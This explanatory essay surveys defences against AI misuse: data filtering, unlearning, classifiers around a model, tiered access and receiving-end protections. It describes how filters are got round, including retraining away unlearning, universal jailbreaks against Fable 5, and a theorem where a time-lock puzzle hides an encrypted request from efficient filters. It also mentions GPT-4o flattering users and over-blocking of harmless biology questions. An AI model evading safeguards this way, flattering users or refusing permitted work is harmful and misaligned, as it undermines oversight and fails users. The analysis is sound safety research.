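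An attacker can also work around filtering without training the model further. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a passage could read it without a model. But a beginner may not understand it, and models are good at explaining specialist text, so a filtered model with a search tool might still help them somewhat.

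These models were small, had no assistant training and knew only a moderate amount of hazardous biology even without filtering. Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that developers often publish too little about their filters to allow precise comparisons.

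### Medicine, hate speech and phishing

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models while trying to keep biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They made the models skip only the medical words in training documents, rather than dropping whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Dropping whole documents was much less effective, reducing performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

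This was a success by the researchers' standard, but the filtered model could hardly answer common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored its answers about four times lower than the unfiltered model's for coherence and relevance, and ten times lower for correctness. A model like this couldn't tell someone how to cut into an abscess, but it also couldn't tell a patient what to expect from the procedure or when to go to hospital. Medical reference books usually list both therapeutic and lethal doses, so filtering out a book to remove one removes the other too.

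O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data with some of the toxic text filtered out, and then trained to refuse, were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of documents, but not for *propensities* such as toxicity, which require no particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

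A model may need to have read insults to recognise and avoid them. The same doesn't seem to apply to technical subjects, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

Filtering the training data cannot remove a model's ability to write phishing emails. Designing a virus requires facts that few documents contain, but a phishing email requires clear prose, a plausible reason to write and perhaps some details about the recipient, and a model learns to handle all of these from ordinary correspondence. Even if a developer deleted every known scam from the training data, the model could still write a bank's fraud warning, which a fraudster could use unchanged. Deleting those examples might also make the model worse at recognising scams.

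### Unlearning

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, which is far cheaper than pretraining it again. One of the strongest methods, *circuit breaking*, needs a collection of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain. When the model reads a passage from the first collection, training pushes its new internal state away from the original one until they point in unrelated directions:

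$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}} \approx 0$$

For the second collection, training keeps the model's internal states as they were. The aim is to scramble only how the model processes harmful passages.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking suppressed hazardous biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, as long as nobody changed the model. Unlike filtering, it also stopped the model from using a hazardous passage in its prompt. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, while the same training didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

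This is probably because the knowledge was never removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a skill without removing it. Unlearning seems to do much the same. Combining unlearning with filtering made models more resistant to several attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant passage.

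Unlearning is therefore most useful as an extra obstacle to misuse when a developer keeps its model's parameters private. It has no obvious use against phishing, because the emails to forget and the emails to retain would be nearly identical. Harmful and useful knowledge overlap almost as much in medicine. Scrambling a model's processing of hateful text might stop it writing slurs, but would probably also make it useless for moderation.

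### Classifiers around the model

Classifiers can block harmful requests and answers without changing the model's skills. An *input classifier* checks each request before the model answers, and an *output classifier* checks the answer and can stop it. Each is usually a smaller model that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful, and the developer chooses how high that estimate must be for the text to be blocked. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones.

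Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That average hides large differences between users. The company had deliberately set the classifiers to catch almost all biology questions, so a biologist might have run into them constantly and a programmer never. In August it retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85%. If people were asking the same questions as before, about 85% of the earlier biology-related handovers had been unnecessary by the company's later standard. These included everyday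 questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to a weaker model, because legitimate research in these fields can look just like dangerous research. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Determined attackers can also get past classifiers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely. Soon after the launch, a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and the company suspended the model. Poireault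 (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when the model returned, a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases.

Even an attack with a 1% chance of success is useful to someone who can keep trying, so Anthropic's stated goal is to make attacks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help with detection, it keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default, which reduces users' privacy.

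Handing a request to a weaker model makes sense when only the strongest models are dangerous. It would do little against phishing, because small models already write personalised emails that people click on. Output classifiers are better suited to hate speech, where most of the evidence is in the text, though many detectors miss hate that contains no slurs or threats.

### A theorem about filters

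Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that there are models no efficient filter can protect. Their main theorem covers filters that read only the prompt and run significantly faster than the model. Real filters are usually like this, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need aligning.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that is slow for everyone except the person who set it. The setter picks two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and asks for the remainder

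$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Someone who knows only *n*, *r* and *t* has to square *r*, take the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat this *t* times in order. Someone who knows the primes can shrink the exponent first:

$$s = r^{e} \bmod n \qquad \text{with} \quad e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$$

If *p* is 5, *q* is 11, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the slow route takes ten squarings. On the short route, *e* is the remainder of 1,024 divided by 40, which is 24. The answer is the remainder of 2²⁴ divided by 55, which is 16. The short route saves no work with numbers this small. But if *t* were a billion, the setter of a realistic puzzle would still need only a few thousand multiplications.

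An attacker can use *s* as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker then has a simple language model write a harmless-looking prompt, using these digits instead of random numbers to choose each next word. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, does the *t* squarings, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter without time for the squarings can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

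The theorem assumes that people who don't know the primes have no shortcut, a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography. It also requires that harmless prompts be varied enough to hide the digits in and that the filter not have full access to the model's internals.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, not that ordinary models behave this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their example is contrived. Someone would have to build the decoding into the model, or training would have to produce it by accident. The model's answer would still be in plain words, so an output classifier might catch it.

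Another of their theorems covers output filters, even those that run for longer than the model, but its proof constructs the standard of harm as well as the model. An answer counts as harmful because of a message locked inside a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. This could represent a business plan whose bad consequences are very hard to foresee, but not a slur or poisoning instructions. Ball and colleagues say output filters are trivial to construct when harm is easy to judge.

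"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that a model's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. The paper's theorems support only the narrower claim that no method of building efficient filters can work for every possible model. A filter may still stop most attacks on a particular model. But the proof relies on filters using less computation than the model, and Fable's classifiers are smaller than Fable. An attacker might exploit this by writing in a code that Fable can decode and its classifiers can't.

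Phishing needs no cryptography at all, because no filter, however powerful, can tell a fraudster's prompt from a bank's if the two are identical.

### One model under two names

If a developer can't tell from a request what someone intends, it can consider who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones.

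The company needs two versions because it can't yet remove the dangerous skill and leave the useful one. A security team looking for a flaw in its own software needs the same ability as a criminal looking for that flaw, so the company leaves the ability in the model and checks the user instead.

Outside the restricted fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. The public gets a very capable model sooner, because the company can release it before refining the classifiers. Established laboratories and security teams benefit most, since they get nearly all of the model's capabilities.

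An independent security researcher, a student or a small laboratory abroad may find it harder to qualify for vetted access. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company said it was working to admit others, and it has since expanded the programmes. Vetting also can't entirely exclude a dishonest employee of an approved organisation or someone who steals an employee's login.

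Access rules would work less well in medicine. A doctor can prove their profession, but the patient with ten days of pills left had no such credential and needed the answer more. The rules would not help against phishing, because nobody could sensibly require a licence to write emails. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a model to write hate speech, apart from researchers who need examples to test detectors.

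### Models that anyone can download

People who have a copy of the model can run it without classifiers, and the developer can't enforce access rules because there is no account to check or close. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Developers also can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes monitoring, access rules and later fixes as largely infeasible once a model's parameters are public.

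Of the approaches above, only pretraining filtering has shown much durability in this setting, and a patient attacker with the right text can probably reverse even that. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones. If so, restricting a leading model gives defenders about that long to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws it can find. Other developers may shorten the delay by training their models on a leading model's answers. Fable's classifiers also try to detect this practice, called *distillation*.

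For phishing, any such delay is already over, since the models used at Braunschweig were small open-weight ones.

### Protection at the receiving end

Defences at the receiving end work regardless of which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it at all.

A stolen password is much less useful if logging in also requires something the thief doesn't have. A code sent by text message helps, but a fake login page can ask for the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. A *passkey* prevents this. The user's phone or computer stores a secret key tied to the real site's address, and proves it has the key by signing a fresh random number from that site. A fake site has a different address, so the device won't sign, however convincing the phishing email was.

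Suppose 1,000 people receive a personalised email, 104 click, as at Braunschweig, and half of those type in their password. The attacker gets into 52 accounts, or about 5 if 90% of the accounts accept only passkeys. With a generic email to people with ordinary passwords, the attacker would have got into about 20, so in this example passkeys more than cancel out the advantage of personalisation.

Passkeys don't help when an email persuades someone to send money. An employer can require a second person to approve large payments, and can confirm new bank details by phoning a number it already has. These checks slow down genuine payments too.

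For hate speech, a social media platform has information that the model's developer lacks, such as how old an account is, how many messages it sends and whether the recipients know the sender. The platform can limit how many strangers a new account may contact without judging whether each message is hateful. This helps most against mass harassment and less against messages in private groups or a single believable rumour, which real users may spread themselves. Determined campaigns may also adapt, as Anthropic's helpful-only model did in its simulated election campaign.

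Some medical misuse requires drugs as well as instructions, so a pharmacist who checks prescriptions or a shop that limits tablet sales can stop someone who already has perfect instructions. Unsafe attempts at self-treatment need a different remedy, which is quick, affordable care, because a person who can get an abscess drained the same day has little reason to ask a model how to do it at home.
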